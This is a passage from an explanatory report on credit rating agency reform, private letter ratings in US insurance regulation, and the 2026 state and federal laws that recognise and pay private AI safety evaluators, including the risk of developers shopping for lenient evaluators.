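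The temporary relief was still in force in June 2023, when the commissioner who welcomed the Regulation M change suggested that the SEC could review the relief. Ten organizations and individuals had asked the SEC to withdraw it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit No-Action Letter* (2022), and a group of researchers made a similar request in the International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023).

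### Access to unpublished information

Section 939B had even less effect. It directed the SEC to remove the rating agencies' specific exemption from Regulation FD. Under that rule, a company that privately gives important information to certain investors or market professionals must also publish it. Critics had noted that Enron's ratings did not reflect the risks it had described to the agencies in confidential presentations.

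The SEC removed Regulation FD's exemption for rating agencies in September 2010. But the regulation also exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, and the SEC noted in a footnote that this exemption remained. The agencies' contracts with issuers already contained confidentiality clauses, or could easily include them, so issuers kept sharing information with the agencies.

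Partnoy blames the agencies' lobbying for the footnote, but the two letters he cites date from March 2009, more than a year before the Act. A simpler explanation is that Congress deleted one exemption and left another that covered the same conversations. Leaving the second exemption may have done no harm, since Bonsall's study of the 1970s suggested that agencies rate companies more accurately when the two have a closer relationship.

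### Free speech, lawsuits and settlements

When investors sued them, the agencies also argued that the First Amendment protects a rating because it is an opinion on a matter of public concern, like a newspaper editorial. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1999, in a case a Colorado school district brought against Moody's.

The defense works less well for structured securities. In 2009 a federal court in New York refused to apply it to the ratings of Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle whose debt was sold to a limited group of investors. In that case, S&P's lead analyst had written of the rating figures that "there is no science behind it". The agencies and Morgan Stanley settled in 2013, reportedly for $225 million. (Partnoy, who describes the case, advised the investors.) CalPERS later settled similar claims with S&P for $125 million and with Moody's for $130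 million.

Under the court's reasoning, an agency that publishes its ratings to everyone has a stronger free-speech defense than one that shows them to a few clients, yet most investors and regulators use public ratings. In section 931 of the Act, Congress declared that rating is "fundamentally commercial in character" and should face the same liability standards as auditing. But Congress cannot decide what the First Amendment protects, and Coffee expected the question to stay open until the Supreme Court answered it.

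In 2013 the US Department of Justice sued S&P under a 1989 law against frauds that affect banks, alleging that S&P had misrepresented its ratings of RMBS and CDOs as independent. The claim avoided part of the free-speech problem because the alleged lie concerned how S&P made its ratings. S&P replied that its statements about its objectivity were "puffery", too vague for investors to rely on, but the judge let the case continue.

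S&P settled with the Justice Department and 19 states in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. It did not admit breaking the law, but it had to withdraw its claim that the government had sued in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US government debt. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million, also without admitting liability.

These are large sums compared with the fees. If S&P's revenue from rating mortgage securities grew steadily from 2002 to 2006, it earned about $820 million from this work in those five years, less than it paid in the settlement. Moody's settlement roughly matched what it had earned. But the agencies paid eight to ten years after the ratings, when many of the managers responsible had presumably left. The prospect of losing the fees later is also a weak deterrent for an agency that thinks it probably won't get caught.

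Partnoy doubts that such cases will be common. The private lawsuits took years and depended on unusually damaging emails. He found that investors had brought no major new cases against the large agencies since the Act.

### The Franken amendment

None of these provisions changed who chose the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have changed this for structured securities.

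Under Franken's plan, the SEC would set up a board with a majority of investor representatives. An arranger that wanted an initial rating would apply to the board, which would assign one of the agencies it considered qualified. The board could choose at random, by rotation or by past performance, but could not consider the arranger's preference. The arranger would still pay a reasonable fee and could buy further ratings from agencies of its choice.

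Under the plan, the issuer would still pay for the rating but would not choose the agency. Coffee considered this one of two ways to make issuer-pays tolerable; the other was to support a market for ratings paid for by subscribers. In the earlier example of agencies A, B and C, A is the most lenient and C the strictest. C has to relax its standards or lose business if the arranger chooses the agency. If the board drew lots instead, each agency would get a third of such deals however strict it was, so C would have no reason to relax its standards.

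Critics raised several objections:

- An agency that is guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to do it well. The board could reward accuracy, but structured securities may take many years to show whether their ratings were right.
- Investors might think the government had endorsed an assigned rating and rely on it more, which is the opposite of what section 939A was for.
- The board might assign difficult deals to agencies without the skill to rate them.
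- An arranger who disliked the assigned rating could buy a better one and advertise that instead.

The last objection is less serious than it sounds, because investors would at least see both ratings. More importantly, assignment does nothing about mistakes all the agencies share. If A, B and C all expect house prices to keep rising, it makes little difference which of them rates the security.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with section 939F of the final Act. This gave the SEC two years to study the idea, including whether it was constitutional and whether it would create moral hazard (encouraging carelessness by seeming to offer official protection). The SEC was then to set up an assignment system as it found "necessary or appropriate", using Franken's design unless it found a better one. In the letter, Coakley treats this as an instruction to create a system, but the wording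 allowed the SEC to decide that none was needed.

The SEC's staff delivered their study in December 2012, five months late. They compared Franken's plan with several alternatives, including a stronger version of an existing rule. Through that rule, the SEC had tried since 2009 to give other agencies the information that an arranger gives the agency it hires, so that they could publish their own ratings. The SEC intended this to expose ratings shopping without anyone having to assign agencies. The staff did not recommend any of the options but suggested a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC did not adopt an assignment system afterward. Ten years later, a rule on the issuer-pays conflict was still on its agenda.

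The SEC had many other rules to write after Dodd-Frank, most of them with firmer deadlines. It could easily put off a plan that had influential opponents, posed practical difficulties and was worded as optional.

### Thwarted or badly designed?

Partnoy concluded in 2017 that regulators had "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". In his view, the large agencies were as profitable as ever and their ratings still had little or no informational value. Moody's shares gained about 355% between the signing of the Act and January 2017, compared with about 112% for the S&P 500 index.

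Partnoy also criticizes the agencies' methods. When S&P rates a company, it scores the risk of the company's country and industry from 1 (lowest) to 6 and combines the two scores using a grid. If the industry scores 1, the combined score is 1 whether the country scores 1, 2 or 3, but it jumps from 2 to 4 when the country score rises from 4 to 5. Partnoy calls such jumps bizarre and notes that S&P cites no data to support them.

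This evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. The share price shows that the reforms did not hurt Moody's business, but a company can also make a lot of money from useful ratings. The jumps in the grid may be crude, but a very unstable country could plausibly be much more dangerous for a company than a moderately unstable one. S&P's long-run default record also counts against him. He replies that anyone who follows market prices and the news could match it, but that is a weaker claim than that the ratings contain little information.

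His charge against the regulators is most convincing on section 11. Congress had voted on the question, the law took effect immediately, and the SEC's staff suspended its practical effect within a day. His account of the other provisions is less persuasive, because Congress itself left the second exemption in Regulation FD, made the Franken plan optional, kept the ban on regulating methods and put the new office inside the SEC. Regulators were slow to carry out section 939A and missed some references to ratings, but Mollengarden is probably right that investors would have kept using ratings even if compliance had been perfect.

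Even the section 11 episode shows a weakness in the Act's design. Congress made the agencies liable while another federal rule still required sellers to quote their ratings, and it gave nobody time to adjust. The agencies could therefore stop a public market by withholding their consent. Congress could have fixed this by capping the liability, phasing it in or changing the disclosure rule, and it could have overruled the SEC's staff at any time, but by early 2017 it had done none of these things.

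## Credit ratings after the reforms, 2011–2026

After the Dodd-Frank Act, the large agencies rated companies more harshly but apparently no more accurately. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012, before and after the Act became law in July 2010. For companies with similar finances, the odds of a junk rating were about 19% higher after the Act. The agencies also gave more false warnings, meaning junk ratings on bonds that did not default within a year. Prices reacted less to downgrades than before, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

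Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. If investors suspect an agency of favoring issuers, it can look more honest by giving low ratings, even to some companies that deserve better. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which gave Moody's and S&P more to gain from a good reputation.

The false warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agency that gives more junk ratings will almost automatically give more false warnings. In S&P's long-run figures, only 0.56% of BB-rated companies default within a year, so nearly every BB rating is a false warning by this definition. The weaker price reactions are harder to dismiss. But the study covers corporate bonds, which were not the main problem before 2008.

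### Commercial mortgage securities

Commercial mortgage-backed securities work like RMBS, but the loans are on properties such as offices and shopping centers. After the crisis, newer competitors, including DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), began to take the business of rating these securities from the three large agencies. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that the entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, particularly on interest-only tranches. As the entrants' market share grew, the established agencies' ratings also became more generous.

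S&P's experience in the same market is a test of the reputation defense. In July 2011 it withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion security that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were already selling, because it had found inconsistencies in its own calculations. The banks had to call off the sale, and arrangers largely stopped hiring S&P for the most common type of commercial mortgage security. (S&P's 2015 settlement with the SEC arose partly from these ratings.)

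Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's ratings with those of its rivals and found that S&P eased its standards after losing the business. It then won some of the business back. A damaged reputation might be expected to make an agency stricter, but easing standards makes sense if S&P mainly needed to repair its reputation with arrangers, who hired the agencies and wanted their sales to go through.

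Both studies measure how generous one agency was compared with another, so neither can establish how high the ratings should have been. They do show that agencies were still under pressure to please issuers after the reforms.

### The rating market and the Federal Reserve

The three large agencies have lost little of the overall market. They had 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 96.5% in 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013), and still have about 95%. There were ten NRSROs in March 2024, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) puts the large three's share of total NRSRO revenue at 91%. These totals don't show how much has changed in newer markets, because most outstanding ratings are on government bonds, which the large agencies dominate.

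Most NRSROs still earn their money mainly from issuers, and SEC examiners have kept finding familiar faults. In 2013 they reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that all three large agencies kept inadequate records. In September 2024 the SEC fined six agencies, including all three large ones, more than $49 million in total for failing to preserve messages about their rating work.

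Public authorities also still rely on ratings when they must act quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted the bond market, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. The terms it published in April required a company to have had an investment-grade rating on March 22 from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, or from two of them if more than one rated it. A company downgraded later could still qualify with a rating of at least BB-. Ford, which S&P cut to junk on March 25, remained eligible.

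The Fed had years of experience supervising banks, but it could not have examined hundreds of companies in a few weeks. Section 939A, which told regulators to remove ratings from their regulations, apparently did not apply to the terms of a lending program. The Fed bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, but the terms also reassured investors about many companies whose bonds it never bought.

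### How a private rating becomes a capital charge

Section 939A does not cover insurance either, because the states regulate it. The state regulators' association, the NAIC, has its own analysts in the Securities Valuation Office (SVO). But since 2004, the NAIC's "filing exemption" has let insurers skip the SVO's review of bonds that an NRSRO has rated. The rating automatically becomes an NAIC designation, which sets how much capital the insurer must hold. The exemption covers roughly 80% of US insurers' fixed-income securities, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

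A rating three notches higher can substantially reduce the capital an insurer must hold against a bond. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six classes of bonds with 20, so almost every notch now has its own capital charge. For a life insurer with $100 million of bonds, the basic charge is about $6.0 million at BB- and $2.2 million at BBB-, so the higher rating frees $3.8 million. If shareholders' money costs ten percentage points more than borrowed money, as in the earlier broker-dealer example, this saves the insurer $380,000 a year.

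The rating does not have to be public. The NAIC's *Private Credit Characteristics* defines a private letter rating as one that the agency communicates only to the issuer and a specified group of investors. Insurers use these ratings mainly for private credit, which includes loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies. An unrated loan goes into the worst class unless the insurer pays the SVO to assess it, so the insurer needs a rating even if its own staff have analyzed the borrower.

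US insurers held 2,850 privately rated securities in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. The value of these holdings grew from $190 billion in 2020 to $352 billion in 2023, when they made up 4.1% of insurers' cash and investments, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). S&P Global (2026) estimates that life insurers alone held more than $408 billion of these securities by September 2025.

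Smaller agencies took nearly all the new business. Moody's, S&P and Fitch together kept rating about 1,000 of these securities, while the smaller agencies' share reached 86% in 2023. These figures come from *Financial Times* articles that Scope Ratings (2026), itself a rating agency, sent to the European markets regulator. Private equity firms had bought many life insurers and wanted quick ratings for unusual investments, and the smaller agencies were willing to provide them.

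Hill and other reformers had hoped that recognizing more agencies would improve ratings. But the NAIC has to treat AAA ratings from all recognized agencies as equal, so an insurer gets no reward for choosing a strict agency.

Egan-Jones has attracted the most criticism. It issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or around 180 each. Moody's analysts handled roughly 48 mortgage deals each in 2006, though rating a deal with many tranches takes more work than rating a loan to one company. Egan-Jones told the *Financial Times* that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new rating, and that much of its other work is simpler updates and subscription ratings.

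The company also says that investors, not issuers, pay for most of its ratings, "thereby assuring independence". This defense is weak when the investor is an insurer, because an insurer, like an issuer, benefits from a high rating.

### The insurance regulators' study

*Private Ratings Among U.S. Insurer Bond Investments Continue to Rise*, published by the NAIC's Capital Markets Bureau in June 2024, examines 109 securities that had an SVO designation until 2023, when an insurer replaced it with one based on a private letter rating. The analysts could therefore directly compare the two designations for each security.

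The designations based on private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, a trade publication's account of the dispute that followed. In 17 cases the change moved a security from junk to investment grade. Eight securities rose by six notches or more, all with ratings from smaller agencies. The *Financial Times*, which found a copy of the study on Egan-Jones's website, reports that 80% of the designations rose and 4% fell. (ThinkAdvisor had earlier put the share that rose at about 97%.)

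Fitch used these results in a December 2024 report that criticized smaller agencies' private ratings. On May 15, 2025, the NAIC (2025) removed the study from its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented", adding that others could misconstrue or misuse the study's information. The NAIC did not say that any figure was wrong. Four days later, Fitch republished its report.

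KBRA accused Fitch of using a withdrawn study to win business, and objected that the 109 securities were a tiny part of the 8,152 that insurers held. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, because Fitch issued more private letter ratings than Moody's or S&P, and KBRA was one of the smaller agencies whose ratings the study questioned.

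The main problem with the sample is that the securities were not chosen at random. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating when it is happy with the SVO's designation, so the sample probably contains many securities that the SVO had judged unusually harshly. The sample's size is a smaller problem. If the gaps had a standard deviation of three notches, an average from 109 randomly chosen securities would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 notches.

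Some gap would therefore appear even if everyone was honest. If the SVO and the agency both make independent errors of about one notch, and the insurer switches whenever the agency's rating is higher, the new ratings will be 1.13 notches higher on average. Typical errors would have to be about 2.4 notches to produce the whole 2.74-notch gap. That seems large for an ordinary company but possible for an unusual private loan.

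The study is thus good evidence that insurers can gain by switching, but it doesn't reliably measure how much too high the other 8,000 ratings were. It also cannot show whether the SVO or the agencies were more accurate. Researchers needed to know what happened to the bonds afterwards to judge that.

### Later evidence

Some of this evidence comes from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi. They found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. One would expect this difference if the private ratings were two to three notches too high. Loss rates were still below 1%, but the economy was fairly healthy in the years they studied.

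Li and colleagues also found that a bond moving from the SVO to a private rating was more than four times as likely to be upgraded as downgraded, Institutional Investor reports. They estimate that life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the risk of public ones. Absolute Strategy Research, a consultancy, had estimated $30 billion to $35 billion. It assumed that all private ratings would move into line with the NAIC's own designations, a risky assumption given how the 109 securities were selected. It also counted the capital insurers would need to maintain their existing buffers, so the two estimates may measure slightly different things.

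KBRA replied that the study's questions were legitimate but that its conclusions about inflated ratings and missing capital depend on assumptions beyond the observed data, according to Private Equity Wire. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports stability scores of 96.1% for the agency's private ratings and 96% for its public ones. These scores don't answer the criticism, because a rating that starts three notches too high and never changes would still count as perfectly stable.

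Drexler and Polacek (2026) make a better counterargument in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They estimate that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, but attribute a substantial part of it to the bonds being harder to sell, which credit ratings aren't supposed to measure. They also found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed reform of capital charges greatly increased their use of private ratings, which suggests that the insurers were trying to reduce those charges.

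The three studies use different comparisons and find similar gaps, so private ratings probably understate risk. It is less certain how much of that risk is default risk. Liquidity cannot easily explain the higher losses that Li and colleagues found, but those losses were rare and occurred in good years, so a recession would be a much better test.

The 2025 failure of the car lender Tricolor shows that the problem isn't limited to private ratings. KBRA gave an AAA rating to the top tranche of securities backed by Tricolor's subprime car loans a few months before the company went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. Egan-Jones pointed out that the "legacy" agencies had missed the trouble at Tricolor too.

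### How regulators and investors responded

The NAIC kept the filing exemption, but in August 2024 it gave the SVO the power to challenge a rating it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. According to KBRA's *Private Credit*, this power was due to begin in January 2026 but was delayed. NAIC minutes from the summer of 2026 record that it was operational by then.

Before asking to remove a rating from the exemption, the SVO must analyze the security and discuss it with the insurer, which can bring in the issuer or the rating agency. According to an NAIC brief on the process, the SVO can make the request only if its own assessment differs from the rating by at least three notches. This protects insurers from disputes over small differences of opinion. But the average gap in the 2024 study was 2.74 notches, so many ratings like those would fall below the threshold.

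The NAIC also plans to examine the agencies themselves. Under a plan the NAIC (2026) discussed that summer, its staff would review each agency's methods with the agency's analysts, test the riskiest kinds of rating in the most detail, and compare selected ratings with their own assessments. The SEC cannot regulate rating methods, but the NAIC doesn't need that power because it can decide which ratings to accept.

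Its work suffered a setback in June 2026, when a cybersecurity breach exposed confidential data from rating agencies. KBRA suspended its ratings data feed to the NAIC, and the SVO had to extend its deadlines for filing private ratings. In September the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). By late October, life insurers were opposing a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

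British regulators are stricter about private ratings. In April 2026 Gareth Truran of the Bank of England said that insurers may use them to inform their internal ratings but not to replace those ratings. This makes it harder for an insurer to reduce its capital requirement by choosing a lenient agency, though its own analysts may also be tempted to be lenient.

Some investors and regulators have singled out Egan-Jones. Apollo's chief executive said that its insurer, Athene, does not use the agency's ratings, and some funds run by BlackRock and Blue Owl do not accept them. Bermuda removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognized agencies in January 2026. In March, responding to the agency's application to rate asset-backed and government securities, the SEC questioned whether it had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". In 2013 the SEC had barred it from rating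 both types of securities for misstating its experience. After a further SEC decision, Egan-Jones referred in a statement to its "path to registration", which suggests that it had not yet obtained the new approvals. It remained an NRSRO for other kinds of rating.

So an agency's reputation can still matter when its ratings are private, at least once it becomes notorious. But investors cannot easily check the record of an agency whose ratings they never see. Several agencies told the *Financial Times* that they would happily publish their private ratings, and KBRA has said it would welcome full European regulation of them.

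### Assessors hired by the regulator

The NAIC had already stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital charges on RMBS after the mass downgrades of those securities. In 2009 it hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each RMBS, and a year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. Because the NAIC chose the assessor, neither issuers nor insurers could choose a more lenient one.

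The NAIC also changed which risk it measured. A rating reflects the risk that investors won't get back everything they were promised. Under the new system, the capital charge depended on whether the insurer would get back less than the bond's value in its accounts.

Suppose a bond promises $100 but PIMCO expects it to repay only $70. An agency would give it a very low grade. But an insurer that has already written the bond down to $65 expects no further loss, so the bond goes into the safest class. This is sensible up to a point, because the insurer has already absorbed the expected loss. But capital is also supposed to cover unexpected losses, and the new system required almost no capital against the possibility that the bond would repay only $50.

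Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, estimate that by 2012 the new system required about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old one. They find no exploitable flaws in the new estimates of risk, so the formula seems to be the main reason for the difference.

The lower capital charges also changed which assets insurers kept. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) compared downgraded mortgage securities with other downgraded assets and found that insurers became much more likely to keep the mortgage securities after the reform. The effect was stronger among insurers that were short of capital. Keeping the securities may have prevented some fire sales, but it also left the weakest insurers holding more risk with less capital behind it. Insurers could no longer shop for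 a better assessment of these securities, but regulators had set the capital charge so low that they had no need to.

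## State recognition and payment of private AI evaluators, 2019–2026

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that give private AI evaluators official status, much as the SEC did for rating agencies in 1975. These evaluators may test whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, or check whether its developer follows its own safety rules. Connecticut has authorized a trial of a similar scheme, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed evaluators. All of these measures let the developer choose its evaluator, and none stops the developer from paying for the evaluation.

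### From regulatory markets to verification organizations

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, proposed the underlying idea in a December 2019 preprint. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that legislators cannot write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. It also argues that if governments leave the details to industry bodies, private companies end up making decisions that belong to voters, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster innovation.

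Their solution is a market in regulation. A government sets the result it wants, such as a limit on how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it, and the government licenses those that can show their methods work. Every bank must then hire a licensed regulator, which might write rules for the bank or automatically sample its transactions.

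The bank both chooses and pays its regulator, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. Hadfield and Clark see this as an advantage because competition for customers should attract investment in better methods. They rely on government oversight to stop private regulators from competing by being lenient.

An independent verification organization (IVO) has a narrower job, because it assesses AI systems and their developers but doesn't govern them. The nonprofit Fathom did much to bring this approach to legislatures. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom turned a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

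Fathom wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. Companies that volunteer would gain customers' trust, clearer legal treatment and access to insurance. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification more naturally than mandatory verification.

### Who recognizes, pays and chooses

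The table compares the two California laws, Connecticut's pilot program and the part of the federal FRONTIER Act that deals with IVOs.

| Measure | Who recognizes the evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses | Legal benefit of a favorable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer may, at market rates | The developer | The audit is relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm |
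| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | The audited company may | The audited company | None under this law |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Not specified | The developer | The verification is admissible in some private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Not specified | The developer | No protection from lawsuits, but no demands for corrective action |

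No state had recognized an evaluator under these laws by December 2026. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Connecticut's pilot begins in July 2027.

### California's two laws

SB 813 creates the more selective status. AI auditors can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency, which will designate them as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. A California Assembly committee analysis calls IVOs "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. The analysis lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups as supporters, and technology trade associations as opponents.

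The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria and the application procedure. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

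An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. The rule forbids a contract that pays $500,000 for an assessment and another $500,000 if the findings are favorable. It removes an incentive that rating agencies faced before 2008, but it doesn't prevent a developer from hiring a different IVO next time.

The law does not require any developer to use an IVO. Its only stated legal benefit applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. This provision doesn't mention whether the developer passed the audit or whether the auditor was an IVO. A court would presumably consider the findings too, so an audit could also help the injured person if the developer had ignored a warning in it.

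An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers much more. According to LawAI, it would have given them a shield against such lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. LawAI's essay also reports that the bill failed, but the state senate approved the amended version 37–0 on August 30. The final version gives an evaluator's approval far less legal force than the SEC's net capital rule gave to a pair of investment-grade ratings.

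The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO on grounds including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The law does not list the failure of a model the IVO assessed, although a serious failure might count as evidence of incompetence. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

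AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and imposes fewer requirements on them. The agency must open a public registry by January 2029. After that, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must be registered. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits information about its business, credentials and procedures. The agency does not check the quality of the auditor's audits, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

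The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on independence:

- An auditor cannot take an assignment if it has a financial or business interest likely to impair its objectivity, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It cannot audit a system that it helped design or operate.
- It cannot assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
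- Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company until their part in it is over.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such waiting period. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from the independence rules above.

The auditor must give the company a signed report that describes any deficiencies and any information the auditor could not get. The law does not require anyone to publish this report. The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

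### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut enacted its pilot scheme in May 2026 as part of a larger AI law. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, and the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Under section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each applicant proposes the risks it will check for, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure success. The department then signs an agreement with each IVO that sets the scope of the IVO's program and minimum standards for its audits.

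AI companies decide whether to take part and which IVO to approach. The law requires organizations applying to become IVOs to have policies against conflicts of interest, but it neither specifies who should pay IVOs nor bans fees that depend on the result. LawAI expects that developers would typically pay.

Suppose an IVO's approved program checks that the AI models in household robots do not injure people, and a robot with a verified model injures a customer. If the customer sues, the manufacturer can tell the court about the verification. It cannot do this in a lawsuit over stolen personal data, even though the pilot also covers privacy risks, or use the verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency. The manufacturer also cannot use the verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

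The department may revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the program was meant to prevent and that harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from an institute at the University of Connecticut, and recommend whether to extend or change it.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed a state technology commission to consider whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and whether measurable standards exist for the risks IVOs would assess. If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider licensing. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

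### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill is a smaller version of their draft Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In early September it was still before two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

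The bill provides for two kinds of assessment. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety framework. The auditor needs no license. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

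Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed IVO. The IVO must judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, not just whether the developer follows them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

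Experts could honestly disagree about this balance, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model is expected to bring benefits of $20 billion a year but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion a year and approve the safety measures. Another that puts it at 3% would calculate a loss of $30 billion and reject them, so the developer would prefer to hire the first.

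Section 5 of the bill, which covers IVOs, leaves that choice to the developer. It has no system for assigning evaluators and no rule about fees. Section 4, which covers the yearly audits, bans payments that depend on the result, but section 5 does not. However, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, and could include such a ban. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding it independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't specify how this requirement applies to an IVO that earns its income from AI developers.

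The developer would have less control after it hires an IVO. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unfavorable report as an issuer could suppress a preliminary rating. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

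The Under Secretary would also have to approve the IVO's methods before licensing it, a power that Congress denied the SEC over rating agencies. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

But the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection is broader than the rating agencies' old exemption from expert liability, which covered only one kind of claim. An IVO that approved a dangerous model could lose its license and future income, but it would rarely have to compensate anyone.

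Developers get no similar protection. A favorable report mainly spares them demands for corrective action. An unfavorable one does not automatically stop them from releasing a model, and section 5 sets no fine for receiving one. In a separate statement, Fathom welcomes the bill but calls for the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers in this area. California's and Connecticut's schemes might survive because they are voluntary for developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

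### What AI companies propose

AI developers have also published proposals for how governments should recognize evaluators. In a policy framework from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer seeks the least demanding or most generous evaluator. This closely resembles rating shopping, but it also includes choosing an evaluator by reputation without first getting several opinions.

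Under Anthropic's plan, large developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. It would then publish a review noting any important claims it disagreed with. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

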